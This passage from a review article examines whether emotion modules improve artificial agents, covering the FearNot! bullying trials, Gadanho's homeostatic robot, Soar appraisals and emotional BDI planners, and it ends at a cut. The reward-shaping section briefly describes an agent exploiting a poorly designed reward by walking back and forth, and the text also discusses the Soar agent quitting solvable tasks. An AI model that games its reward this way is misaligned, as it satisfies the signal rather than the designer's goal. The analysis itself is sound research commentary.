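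In Germany, 13 children in the program had become defenders by the last assessment, compared with 4 in the control group. This difference was significant in a simple test but fell just short of significance in a second analysis, which accounted for the fact that children in the same class are not independent of each other. In that analysis, the odds of becoming a defender were about three times as high in the program as in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 10.86. In the UK, fewer children became defenders in the program (15) than in the control group (22), but this difference was not significant.

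The new defenders in Germany had been more popular from the start than children who stayed uninvolved. In their first session with the program, they had also given more reasons that took account of what others might think or feel. Vannini and colleagues took this as a sign that the program contributed to the change. But the same pattern could also appear if popular and perceptive children were the most likely to become defenders anyway.

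The two studies found fewer victims in the UK and more defenders in Germany, but neither country showed both effects. Vannini and colleagues suggest that British children had little new to learn from the program, because seven of the British schools had already taken part in anti-bullying programs, compared with one German school. That might explain why the UK gained no new defenders, but it makes the benefit to British victims harder to explain, since the earlier programs should have left less room for that improvement too. Because the studies tested several outcomes across two countries and two follow-ups, some of the positive results may be due to chance.

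### What the emotion module contributed

Both studies measured changes in children. Nobody tested whether John, Luke or any other character would give something up to help another. Luke was written as a bully, so testing him would mostly have shown how well he fit that role. Teaching with emotional characters is a legitimate use of the technology, but the results provide no evidence that an emotion module makes an agent treat others better.

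The trial also cannot separate the effect of the emotion module from that of the rest of the program. Children in the program group saw bullying acted out, practiced giving advice and spent three sessions on a subject that the control classes covered only in an introductory talk. Sapouna and colleagues considered adding lessons led by teachers but decided against it because they could not have separated the lessons' effect from the software's. Similarly, to learn what the emotions contributed, they would have needed a third group using a version of FearNot! with the same scenes and opportunities to give advice, but with characters that followed a script.

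An earlier, scripted version had the same characters, but their behavior was fixed in advance and children chose advice by pressing a button. Tests of it in Portuguese, English and German schools found that children believed in the characters and felt empathy for them, so neither response required a working emotion module. Dias and Paiva then tried the FAtiMA version with eleven children at a Portuguese school. As with the scripted version, the children felt sorry for John and angry at Luke.

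The children did rate the conversations with FAtiMA's John as more realistic (1.9 against 2.4, on a scale where 1 is best), and they were more inclined to think that they had helped him (1.27 against 1.8). Dias and Paiva attribute the better ratings to the conversation itself and to the victim acting on the children's suggestions. A designer could provide both without computing fear, for example by letting children type freely and having John follow their advice on the second attempt. Eleven children are also too few to settle the matter, and Dias and Paiva call their results very limited.

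### Later uses of FAtiMA

After the bullying project, researchers added models of culture, psychological drives and empathy to FAtiMA, until the architecture became hard to use. A modular version then let users switch off the parts they did not need. In *FAtiMA Toolkit*, Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues (2021) split the architecture into separate software libraries, so a developer can use the emotion component alone or leave it out. This would make an ablation straightforward, but none of the applications they describe includes one.

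In several training games, the player has to deal with a character who has emotions. In Space Modules Inc., players work in customer service for a maker of spaceship parts. Their score depends on the customer's emotional state at the end of the call, so the emotion module is partly a way to grade them. In a police interrogation demonstration, a virtual suspect answers questions according to its mood.

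Some later work gave the characters a form of empathy, or at least the ability to predict what others would feel. Rodrigues, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2015), in *A Process Model of Empathy for Virtual Agents*, tested how their empathy model affected observers. They showed 77 people a scene with a small group of agents and found that the model changed how people perceived and described the agents' interactions. Aylett and Louchart (2008), in *If I were you*, let an agent run each possible action through a second appraisal to estimate its emotional impact. The agent then chose the action with the greatest impact, because the aim was interesting drama. It could therefore choose an action because it would cause distress, rather than use the prediction to avoid causing it.

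The toolkit also includes a number from 1 to 100 for how willing an agent is to act in another's interest. The designer writes rules that set this number, so a friend may rate higher than a stranger, and someone who has been rude may rate lower. The number is not an emotion, and an agent that helps a friend because of it is behaving as its designer specified.

In a study using the Portuguese card game Sueca, two robots each played with a human partner. One robot had emotions about its own play, while the other had emotions about the team's play and expressed "group shame" when it or its partner played badly. People found the second robot more likeable and trustworthy. The study compared two emotion models and included no robot without one. A search algorithm chose the cards, and the emotions affected only what the robots said and how they moved.

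Mascarenhas and colleagues also give an example in which mood does affect play. A designer can link how many moves a chess program looks ahead to the character's mood, so that it plays better in a good mood. This may make the character more lifelike, but it also makes the character play worse in a bad mood, which always searching at the highest depth would avoid.

The toolkit's only measure of how well an agent looked after itself comes from the survival game Don't Starve Together. A character named Walter, with 19 hand-written decision rules, survived for 1.8 days of game time. Two years later, students at the University of Lisbon replaced the rules with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method that tries many sequences of actions and picks the most promising. Their agent survived for 5 days on average.

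## Emotion as a learning signal: Gadanho's robot and the Soar agent

The characters in EMA and FAtiMA choose among actions that a designer wrote for them, and their emotions do not teach them new skills. But in a robot that learns by trial and error, emotion can serve as the reward. Sandra Clara Gadanho and John Hallam began testing this idea at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s. In *Exploring the Role of Emotions in Autonomous Robot Learning* (1998), they asked whether emotions could help a simulated robot supply its own motivation. Their results suggested that emotions can break a task into manageable parts by focusing the robot's attention on what is relevant at the time.

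### A robot that has to feed itself

The fullest results come from Gadanho's (2003) *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*. The robot is a simulated Khepera, a small machine with two motorized wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect light and nearby objects. It moves around a closed maze with lights in two opposite corners. Every step drains its battery, and hard use of the motors drains it faster. The robot's three goals are to keep its energy up, avoid collisions and keep moving.

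Each light marks an energy source, which the robot has to bump into to release energy. The energy is available only briefly and only through the light sensors at the robot's rear, so the robot must quickly turn its back to the light. After a few rounds the source runs out and its light goes off. The source recovers too slowly to keep the robot going, so the robot has to find the other source. The goals conflict, since a robot that never bumped into anything would run out of energy.

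Gadanho gave the robot three ready-made behaviors: avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls. None is reliable, and wall-following sometimes leaves the robot stuck against a wall. The robot has to learn which behavior to use, and it also needs a way to tell when to choose again. In a simple grid world, it could choose each time it moved to a new cell, but a real robot's sensor readings change slightly all the time. If it chooses too often, no behavior has time to work, and the neural networks that store what it has learned receive long runs of nearly identical examples and tend to forget the rare informative ones. If it chooses too rarely, it may keep pushing against a wall.

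### Reward and interruption

The original controller, EB ("emotion-based"), used one emotion module for both problems. The module combined perceptions and internal values into an emotional state with several dimensions. This state set the reward at each step, and a significant change in it interrupted the current behavior. Gadanho based this design on the literature on emotion, where pleasant and unpleasant feelings act as rewards and punishments, and where Simon and Sloman had linked emotion to interruption. Gadanho and Hallam (1999), in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control*, compared the interrupts with more traditional ways of detecting relevant events and found that the interrupts made learning more efficient.

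In the successor, EBII, Gadanho replaced the emotion model with three homeostatic variables: energy, welfare (which falls when the robot collides with something) and activity (which falls when it stays still). Gadanho explains in *Emotional and Cognitive Adaptation in Real Environments* that the purpose was to distinguish clearly between goals and emotions.

Each variable is in a target, recovery or danger state. Energy, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves its target state when it falls below 0.6 and returns only when it reaches 0.9. Like a thermostat, this prevents constant switching around a single threshold. EBII combines the three variables into one number, well-being, which serves as the reward:

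φ = c<sub>s</sub>r<sub>s</sub> + Σ c<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>h</sub>)w<sub>h</sub> + c<sub>p</sub> Σ r<sub>p,h</sub>w<sub>h</sub>

Here φ is well-being, h stands for each variable in turn, and w<sub>h</sub> is that variable's importance: 1.0 for energy, 0.6 for welfare and 0.4 for activity. The three terms work as follows:

- **Current state.** The value r<sub>s</sub> is 1 if every variable is either in its target state or improving. Otherwise it is negative and equals the largest weighted shortfall among the variables that are neither. The coefficient c<sub>s</sub> is 0.6.
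- **Change of state.** The coefficient c<sub>t</sub> is 1.0 when a variable reaches its target state and −1.0 when it enters danger. It is −0.4 for a fall from target to recovery, 0.4 for a rise from danger to recovery, and 0 when nothing changes.
- **Predicted change.** The value r<sub>p,h</sub> runs from −1 to 1, depending on whether the robot's sensors suggest that a variable is about to improve. The coefficient c<sub>p</sub> is 0.2.

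Suppose welfare and activity stay in their target states and there are no predictions from the sensors. When energy slips just below 0.6, it is 0.3 short of the optimal range, which is a third of the largest possible shortfall. The current state contributes 0.6 × −0.33 = −0.2 and the loss of the target state contributes −0.4, so well-being is −0.6. If energy falls further, to 0.45, well-being is −0.3. Once the robot starts charging, well-being jumps to 0.6, although the battery is still low. At the step when energy reaches 0.9, the robot receives another 1.0, for a total of 1.6.

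Gadanho modeled the last two terms on emotions. A variable that reaches its target, or is about to, corresponds to happiness, and one that leaves its target corresponds to sadness. The same events also interrupt the robot's behavior. Between these events, the robot continues what it was doing and does not learn.

Two of the predictions behind these interrupts are simple to compute. For energy, the robot checks whether its reading of light or available energy differs from the recent average by more than a small tolerance and more than 2.5 standard deviations. For activity, it receives a warning at regular intervals if it has barely moved for a long time. The activity warning is close to Simon's "impatience", which needed only a clock.

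### What happened when the emotion model went

Gadanho ran each controller in 100 trials of three million steps. The robot started each trial with a full battery at a random place in the maze. The figures below are averages over the last 500,000 steps, when learning should have settled. Distance measures how much ground the robot covered.

| Controller | Mean energy | Steps with a collision | Distance |
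|---|---|---|---|
| EB, with the emotion model | 0.54 | 2.14% | 1.98 |
| EBII, with goal variables instead | 0.61 | 1.21% | 1.68 |
| Interrupts as in EBII, but no learning | 0.25 | 1.20% | 1.84 |
| LEC, which learns but switches at fixed intervals | 0.09 | 4.36% | 0.78 |
| Random choice at fixed intervals | 0.02 | 3.74% | 0.83 |

EBII, the version without an explicit emotion model, kept more energy and collided less than EB, though it covered less ground. Gadanho describes the two as performing similarly and the improvements in energy and collisions as slight. The robot could therefore do without an emotional state on the task for which EB had been designed. The comparison doesn't show that the emotion model was harmful, because EBII also had a new reward formula and a new set of interrupting events.

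The comparison with random choice shows that both controllers were competent, but not why. A robot with EBII's interrupts but no learning did better on every measure than LEC, which learned but chose a behavior at fixed intervals. It also had about as few collisions as the full EBII. Learning more than doubled the robot's energy, but the low collision rate seems to have come from interrupting behaviors at the right time.

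Gadanho also removed parts of EBII one at a time:

| Part removed | Mean energy | Steps with a collision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.21% | 1.68 |
| Current state, from the reward | 0.42 | 0.56% | 2.17 |
| Changes of state, from the reward | 0.57 | 1.07% | 1.67 |
| Predictions, from the reward | 0.62 | 1.09% | 1.67 |
| Changes of state, as interrupts | 0.52 | 2.67% | 2.03 |
| Energy predictions, as interrupts | 0.00 | 0.00% | 2.37 |

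When Gadanho removed the events modeled on emotions from the reward, the robot took longer to learn, especially without the changes of state, but its final results differed little. The events also carried some information of their own, since a robot rewarded only for them still learned to keep its energy at 0.42.

The same events were essential as interrupts. Without energy predictions, the robot traveled around the maze and never recharged, presumably because it carried on with its current behavior while the energy was available. Without activity predictions, it eventually stopped moving and stayed where it was, because no more events occurred that could prompt a new choice. This is good evidence for the interrupt mechanism that Simon proposed, although the interrupt the robot most needed signaled an opportunity instead of a threat. It is weaker evidence for emotion, because Gadanho ran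 these ablations on the version without an explicit emotion model, and the interrupts that mattered most came from a timer and a test for unusual sensor readings.

Removing a whole goal from the reward had predictable effects. Collisions rose to 2.89 percent without the welfare goal. Without the activity goal, the robot moved only when its energy was low and no light was near. It kept more energy (0.68) and had fewer collisions (0.50 percent), which would have looked like an improvement if distance had not been measured.

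The robot kept its goals through setbacks, in the limited sense that nothing in EBII could change them. Learning changed the value of each behavior but not the targets or weights, so the robot had no equivalent of EMA's distancing and couldn't raise its well-being by treating energy as less important. But these goals were needs that the designer had built in, and nobody gave the robot a separate task to complete while its battery ran down. It was also alone in the maze, so the experiments could not show how it would treat others.

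### Emotion and cognition in ALEC

Gadanho's last controller, ALEC, added a set of learned rules to EBII. Neural networks generalize from one situation to similar ones, so they can miss important exceptions. A rule can record an exception, for example that the robot should avoid obstacles when its welfare is low and there are many obstacles nearby. Whenever a rule applies, ALEC adds 1.0 to the learned value of the behavior the rule specifies, which makes that behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

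In the second version of ALEC, a rule counts as successful if the behavior moves a variable into its target state or out of danger. This version reached a mean energy of 0.69, with collisions in 0.74 percent of steps. Mean energy was 0.48 with learning in the rules alone and 0.61 with learning in the networks alone, a setup equivalent to EBII. Gadanho calls the rules the cognitive system and EBII the emotion system, and concludes that the two work better together than either alone.

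The conclusion is sound for these two learning methods, but their names can mislead. ALEC's "emotion system" is Q-learning with a reward based on homeostatic variables. It estimates long-term value across all situations, while the rules cover a few situations precisely and look only one decision ahead. These differences can explain why the two methods complement each other without any reference to emotion.

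A third version simplified the reward further by dropping both emotion-like terms. The reward now depended only on the current state of the variables, which left the rules to learn from changes. Mean energy was again 0.69, and collisions fell to 0.55 percent. Gadanho found some statistical differences between the two versions but judged their final performance to be very similar. The events still interrupted behavior but no longer contributed to the reward.

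### Appraisals in Soar

Gadanho reduced emotion to a few goal variables, but a group at the University of Michigan added a detailed theory of emotion to Soar, an existing cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, decision procedures and learning mechanisms on which researchers build many agents. In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) gave Soar eleven of the sixteen appraisal variables in a theory by the psychologist Klaus Scherer.

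They argue that an agent needs this information whether or not anyone calls it emotional. To decide what to attend to, it has to know what is sudden or relevant to its goal. To decide what to do, it has to know whether the situation helps or hinders that goal. When it acts, it has to predict the result to notice when something has gone wrong. In their model, emotions are a byproduct of computing these things.

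Their main test used Eaters, a grid world similar to Pac-Man in which the agent tries to reach a given square. It can see only the four neighboring squares, but it has an estimate of its distance from the goal that ignores walls. The agent uses this estimate in an appraisal called conduciveness. An open square that brings the agent closer is highly conducive, while a wall or a square that leads away is not.

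The current set of appraisals is the agent's emotion. Its mood moves 10 percent of the way toward that emotion in each cycle and also fades by 1 percent. Emotion and mood together make up a feeling, so a setback after a run of progress produces a weaker negative feeling than the same setback after a run of trouble. To get the intensity of a feeling, Soar averages most of the numerical appraisals and multiplies the result by a surprise factor:

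surprise = (1 − OP) × (1 − DE) + OP × DE

OP is the probability the agent assigned to its prediction, and DE is how far the outcome differed from that prediction. If the agent was 80 percent sure and turned out to be right, the factor is 0.2, and if it was wrong, the factor is 0.8. If the other appraisals average 0.5, the intensities are 0.1 and 0.4. A correct prediction made with certainty produces no feeling.

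In this model, feelings directly affect only the decision whether to give up. When a wall blocks every route closer to the goal, the agent sets a subtask, such as getting to the far side of the wall. If it has a negative feeling during a subtask, it may abandon the maze, and the weight of that option grows exponentially with the feeling's intensity.

Marinier and colleagues ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. It always finished the first two, which needed no subtasks. It sometimes gave up on the next two, although it could have solved them. The fifth had no solution, and the agent gave up on it slightly sooner than in its failed attempts at the fourth. They write that the agent's negative feelings justified its giving up when it failed, but those feelings caused it to give up, so they can't also show that giving up was right. By the standard of goal stability, the agent should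 have given up only on the fifth maze.

A simple rule could use the same information. At each new subtask, Soar already checks whether the agent is closer to the goal than at any earlier subtask, so a programmer could make the agent quit after several subtasks without progress. Marinier and colleagues accept that an agent could do this without emotions, but call emotion a natural way to do it. They did not test their agent against such a rule.

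The Michigan group then used the same feelings for learning. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) describes a version in which the intensity of a feeling is an intrinsic reward, and reports that this significantly speeds learning. Robert Marinier's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, also derives automatic settings for how fast the agent learns and how much it explores.

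### Why an extra reward speeds learning

The speed-up is easier to interpret with a standard technique called reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards along the way to guide learning. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor and has to take four steps to the right. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving and nothing before that. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-learning formula gives these values for stepping right from each square, assuming the agent walks straight to the goal each time:

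| After run | First square | Second square | Third square | Fourth square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The learned value of the reward spreads back one square per run, so the agent knows nothing useful at the first square until the fourth run. The delay is far longer in a large maze, where the agent may wander for a long time before it finds the goal even once. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step toward the goal and −1 for every step away, the agent values a step to the right at 0.5 after taking it once, and can already tell that it is better than a step to the left. The agent learns faster because the designer has built the direction of the goal into the rewards.

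Shaping can also reward the wrong behavior. If the designer rewards steps toward the goal but forgets to penalize steps away, the agent can keep earning 1 by walking back and forth. A safer method is to give every square a score, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 along the corridor, and base the extra reward on the change in score. Without discounting, a step from 2 to 3 earns 1 and the step back loses 1, so walking back and forth earns nothing. With discounting, the designer multiplies the new score by the discount factor before subtracting the old one. In both cases, the best route remains the best.

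Conduciveness in Soar works much like the extra reward in the corridor. It depends on whether a square is open and brings the agent closer to the goal. An agent that receives this information at every step should learn faster than one rewarded only on arrival, whether or not the designer calls the signal emotion. Isolating emotion's contribution would require comparing the emotional agent with one that receives a plain reward for reducing the same distance estimate.

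Soar's emotional reward differs from simple shaping in its surprise factor, which approaches zero as the agent's predictions become more confident and more accurate. This might be useful, because the extra reward would guide the agent early in learning and then fade. But if the agent has no idea how a move will turn out and gives its prediction a probability of 0.5, the surprise factor is 0.5 whatever happens. Between two equally good routes, an agent that maximized this reward would therefore prefer the one it couldn't predict. Feeling intensity is also not a change in a fixed score, so the reward isn't guaranteed to leave the best route unchanged.

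In *Learning by Appraising*, Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva applied appraisal-based reward to a harder case, an agent with only limited perception of its environment. They built the reward from four features, each inspired by a dimension of appraisal theory and each evaluating some aspect of the agent's history with its environment. Such a reward can help by reflecting history that the agent's sensors miss, which is different from shaping its behavior toward a known goal. For example, an agent looking for food may be unable to see which of two bushes it has just emptied. A reward that takes its past visits into account can send it to the other bush.

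That is an advantage over a reward based only on food. For a fair comparison, an agent without emotions would need the same record of past visits, perhaps as a memory or as a bonus for places it has not visited recently. The designers would also have to tune it as carefully, since the relative weights of four reward features can matter as much as the features themselves.

### Whether the word "emotion" adds anything

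Some researchers use an ordinary learning program to model emotions, rather than using emotions to guide learning. In 2014 Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker derived joy and distress from the corrections a reinforcement learner makes to its estimates, and hope and fear from the value it assigns to its current situation. In simulations, joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, fear faded when nothing bad followed, and joy faded when a reward was repeated.

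The last result follows from the arithmetic. If an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 initially expects no reward but receives 10 each time it does a one-step task, its surprise is 10 the first time, 5 the second and 2.5 the third. Calling this surprise "joy" may help psychologists understand emotion, or help people follow what an agent is learning, but it gives the agent no new ability.

EBII's goal system does not explicitly model emotions, but Gadanho writes that emotions still strongly inspired its mechanisms, and that one could argue that well-being is a feeling that summarizes the robot's overall state. Robot engineers had often handled reward and interruption separately, but the psychological literature connected the two and suggested that one system could supply both.

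The history of the controllers supports this. Gadanho started with a model of emotion, found that it worked, and then identified which properties the robot needed. Other engineers had already found parts of the solution in different ways, some by interrupting a robot's behavior when its perceptions changed and others by interrupting it when the robot reached a goal. Emotion gave Gadanho good ideas, but a designer building a similar robot today can start from EBII and leave the emotion model out.

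Researchers still look to emotion for better learning signals. *Play with Emotion* (2022) used rewards based on arousal in a racing game and reported better exploration. It built on Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with hard-to-find rewards, so the relevant baseline is Go-Explore without arousal. *Emotion-inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes a homeostatic framework for agents that struggle to explore when feedback is sparse or to adapt when their environment changes. Gadanho's experiments give some reason to expect homeostatic variables to help with these problems, but no reason to expect that naming them after emotions improves the results.

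Marinier and colleagues argue that appraisal variables such as relevance and conduciveness give an agent a language for control that does not depend on the task. A designer still has to specify what counts as progress in each new environment, but the rest of the system can use the result without modification. They used much of the same machinery for a simple button-pressing task and for the mazes, which shows that the variables can be reused. To test whether reuse also improves learning, a researcher could move a trained agent to a new kind of task with its emotional reward unchanged and compare it with an agent whose designer had written a plain reward for each task.

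## Emotions that decide when a planning agent keeps or drops a goal

The Soar agent sometimes gave up on mazes it could have solved, because a negative feeling was enough to end the attempt. Designers of planning agents had long studied the underlying problem of when to stick to a plan and when to reconsider it, and some proposed using emotions to decide.

Most of this work uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *Designing emotional BDI agents* (Sánchez-López and Cerezo, 2019) traces them to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. Such an agent stores beliefs (information about the world and itself), desires (what it is motivated to bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to). In each cycle it updates its beliefs, generates options, chooses among them and acts. Committing to a plan saves effort because, for example, a robot that has decided to take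 the stairs can ignore everything that would matter only if it took the elevator.

A planning agent has to decide when to reconsider its intentions, because the world keeps changing while it thinks and acts. If it reconsiders after every step, it may get nothing done, but if it never reconsiders, it will keep pursuing a goal that has become impossible or pointless. This commitment problem is a practical version of the question of goal stability.

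### Commitment without emotion

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for studying such trade-offs. An agent on a grid pushes tiles into holes while the environment changes unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both the agent and the environment. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend largely on the environment.

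David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in 1991 to test how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Their "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while their "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time on deliberation that changed nothing. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agent did better because it noticed that its target had gone or that a better one had appeared. Performance also depended on how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

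Neither agent had emotions. An emotion module meant to solve the commitment problem should therefore do at least as well as a fixed policy suited to the environment, or keep working when the environment starts changing faster or slower and the fixed policy no longer suits it.

### Hope and fear in logic

Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2007), in *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents*, proposed hope and fear as the trigger for replanning. Decision theory often leaves an agent with several plans that look about equally good, and they argued that emotions could help it choose. They took the definitions of the two emotions from the OCC model and rewrote them in a formal logic for planning agents. With π for a plan and κ for a goal, the definitions are:

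- intention(π, κ) = the agent believes that it is able to carry out π, that κ is one of its goals, and that π might achieve κ
- hope(π, κ) = intention(π, κ), and the agent is committed to π
- fear(π, not κ) = hope(π, κ), and the agent believes that π might fail to achieve κ

Fear therefore always comes with hope. Steunebrink and colleagues proved that both emotions about a plan end once the agent has carried it out. They also proved that an agent that can predict exactly what its plan will do never has fear, and that an agent has neither hope nor fear about a plan it believes has no chance of reaching the goal.

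Under their rule, an agent with hope and no fear keeps its plan. An agent with both keeps the plan as long as hope is stronger and looks for another once fear is stronger. The intensity of each emotion depends on how much the goal matters and how likely success or failure is, and the two intensities always add up to the same total.

For example, suppose a hospital robot has to bring a blood sample to the laboratory by noon, a goal worth 80, and plans to go through three automatic doors. If intensity is value multiplied by probability, as in EMA, its morning might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

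| Time | Event | Chance of success | Hope | Fear | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | The robot sets off | 0.9 | 72 | 8 | Keep the plan |
| 11:45 | The first door opens slowly | 0.7 | 56 | 24 | Keep the plan |
| 11:50 | The second door opens on the third try | 0.55 | 44 | 36 | Keep the plan |
| 11:54 | The third door stays shut | 0.3 | 24 | 56 | Replan |
| 11:55 | The planner finds a route through the loading bay | 0.6 | 48 | 32 | Keep the new plan |

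The robot changes its route but the sample keeps its value of 80, which is good for goal stability, whereas EMA's distancing would have reduced that value. But the emotions add little, because fear overtakes hope exactly when the chance of success falls below one half, whatever the goal's value. A programmer could get the same behavior with the rule "replan when the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed."

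That rule also ignores alternative plans. At 11:50 the loading bay might have given the robot a 0.8 chance of arriving on time, but the robot kept a plan with a 0.55 chance because nothing had triggered replanning. If the planner had found nothing better at 11:54, it could have returned the old plan. Fear would then still have been stronger than hope, so the robot would have replanned in the next cycle and the one after, much like an extremely cautious agent in the Tileworld.

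The rule doesn't cover the case in which an agent most clearly ought to consider quitting. Once the robot believes its plan is certain to fail, hope and fear both disappear, so the conditions for keeping or replacing the plan no longer apply. The rule also doesn't specify when to drop the goal itself.

Steunebrink and colleagues proved these properties but ran no experiment. They planned to try the model on iCat, a cat-shaped robot with an expressive face, as a companion for elderly people or a cooking assistant. According to Sánchez-López and Cerezo, a later formalization by Steunebrink and others, published in 2012, leaves out the influence of emotions on reasoning. Sánchez-López and Cerezo also describe a logic by Dastani and Lorini in which coping can remove an intention or weaken a belief or a goal, so that logic carries the same risks of resignation and distancing that appeared in EMA.

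### Anger at a liar in the Tileworld

*Towards an Architecture for Emotional BDI Agents*, by Pereira, Oliveira and colleagues, sets out the components an emotional agent should have to cope with a fast-changing environment, but the architecture is only conceptual.

Jiang, Vidal and Huhns (2007) ran a test in *EBDI*. Their agent first updates its emotions in response to new information, then revises its beliefs and chooses an intention. If this choice changes its emotions again and there is time, the agent goes through its beliefs, options and intentions once more before it acts. A change of emotion therefore determines whether the agent reconsiders, which directly answers part of the commitment problem.

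Jiang and colleagues tested an agent whose emotions changed the priority it gave to other agents' information. They put it and two other agents in a Tileworld of 35 by 35 squares, where tiles and holes each lasted 60 cycles. The agents could see only what was in front of them and had to rely partly on one another's reports. One of the other two always told the truth, and one always lied to keep the tiles and holes for itself. The emotional agent became angry at an agent that lied and gave that agent's information lower priority. It became thankful to an agent that told the truth and gave that agent's information higher priority.

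The three agents filled similar numbers of holes early on, but the emotional agent always finished with the most. Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation dozens of times and plotted one run of 20,000 cycles, but they did not report final scores, averages or a measure of spread.

The result is plausible, since an agent that learns to ignore a liar should waste fewer trips. But a tally of each agent's false reports would serve the same purpose, and none of the competitors had one. The competitors also differed in honesty, so the emotion module was not the only thing that varied. All versions of the emotional agent could deliberate a second time, so the experiment could not show whether doing so helped.

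### Emotions that change priorities

A more detailed method comes from Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Using Emotions to Enhance Decision-Making*. Their agent has several goals at once and uses emotions to decide which matters most at the moment. Each goal has a fixed value v, a priority r that can change, and a degree of achievement d between 0 and 1, which is the agent's current estimate that it will eventually reach the goal. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest expected total of

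d × v × (r / highest possible priority)

summed over all its goals. It looks only one step ahead, which keeps the calculation cheap. Antos and Pfeffer intended the changing priorities to make up for this short horizon.

Their simulations used three emotions. Fear raises a goal's priority when the estimate for that goal drops by more than a set threshold. Hope does the same when the estimate rises. Boredom changes the priorities at random when the total has barely varied for ten rounds, so that the agent tries something new.

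Suppose a rover has two goals, collecting rocks and staying safe, each with a value of 1 and a priority of 5 out of 10. It expects achievement levels of 0.9 for rocks and 0.4 for safety if it continues, and 0.6 for both if it retreats. Continuing scores 0.65 and retreating 0.60, so the rover continues. If fear after a near fall then raises the priority of safety to 10 and, for simplicity, the expected levels stay the same, continuing scores 0.85 and retreating 0.90, so the rover retreats. Fear makes this agent defend the threatened goal, whereas in FAtiMA it made a timid character abandon the goal of fighting back.

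The main test was a gambling problem known as a restless bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses one of five arms, like levers on slot machines. Each arm is in a good, medium or bad state, and any arm can change state in any round, even if nobody has pulled it. The emotional agent had one goal per arm, to obtain a high reward from it. Antos and Pfeffer ran each agent 100 times and recorded the average payoff per round:

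| Agent | 30 rounds | 100 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional (average of six versions) | 3.64 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Chooses at random | 1.91 | 3.03 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Switches arms when payoffs fall by over 30% | 1.29 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Learns payoffs but does not track changes | 3.15 | 2.93 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| Best waiting rule | 5.64 | 4.46 | 4.13 | 4.16 |
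| Knows the state of every arm | 8.75 | 8.73 | 8.83 | 8.72 |

The emotional agent beat the three simple competitors at every run length. The six versions used different thresholds, so the result did not depend on picking the best setting. But at 1,500 rounds, one version scored 2.36, no better than random choice. At 100 rounds, the average lead over random choice was only about 8 percent.

For comparison, the "waiting rules" are commitment policies without emotion. An agent stays with an arm while it is good, leaves when it turns bad, and waits a fixed number of rounds before considering it again. The best of these rules earned about 31 percent more than the emotional agent at 1,500 rounds. But picking that rule in advance would have required knowing how the arms behaved, and the average waiting rule earned only about 2.45. Emotional priorities may therefore be a reasonable choice when there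 is no time to tune a plain rule.

The second test was a foraging game on a 10 by 10 field with food, eight friends and eight enemies. Friends and enemies looked alike, but a friend gave the agent 100 health points and an enemy took 100 away. They gathered in different areas depending on the season, which the agent could not observe. After an enemy hurt it, fear raised the priority of avoiding danger, and after a friend helped it, hope lowered that priority. Over 500 moves, the emotional agent ended with more health than a random agent and three scripted ones. Its final health was close to that of a planner that used a simplified 144-state model of the game.

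Much of this advantage could come from remembering the outcome of the last encounter. Friends and enemies cluster, so an agent does well to avoid strangers if the last one hurt it. The planner's model included that outcome, and the planner did better than the emotional agent. The game also weakens the claim that the emotions are independent of the task. Antos and Pfeffer define hope as raising a goal's priority, but in the foraging game hope lowered the priority of avoiding danger.

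They acknowledge that their competitors were fairly simple and that the results provide little evidence about problems with known optimal solutions. Neither test included a competitor with the same goals and estimates but fixed priorities, so the scores can't measure how much the emotions added.

### When a good strategy suddenly fails

Kim and Kang (2026) include that kind of ablation in *Biologically-inspired emotional processing for adaptive decision-making in non-stationary environments*. They gave a learning agent eight emotion-like signals, a memory for surprising events and a learning rate that rises after surprises. The agent chose among five options over 200 trials. Its strongest competitor was UCB, a standard method that favors options with high past rewards and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

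In one environment the best arm changed abruptly at trial 100, so an agent had to drop a strategy that had worked well. The full system earned an average of 0.819 per trial, compared with 0.769 for UCB. It also earned more than UCB when changes came at random times (0.762 against 0.674), but less when the best arm alternated between two options every 40 trials (0.801 against 0.852).

In the sudden-change environment, switching off only the emotional signals raised the average reward by 0.05 percent and made the agent recover very slightly faster. Removing the memory and the variable learning rate lowered the reward by 1.91 percent, and removing all three lowered it by 2.24 percent. Kim and Kang take the larger combined losses as evidence that the parts work together, but the emotions contributed at most about a third of a percentage point in these comparisons. With all three removed, the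 agent would still have earned an average reward of about 0.80, so most of its lead over UCB came from the underlying ordinary learner.

The tests favored the full system in other ways. Kim and Kang chose the fear threshold to suit the noise in the two environments where their agent won. The agent's memory also used the time elapsed in each run, which the competitors ignored. Kim and Kang acknowledge that information about the current phase may have helped their agent when changes came at random.

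### Temptation and manipulation

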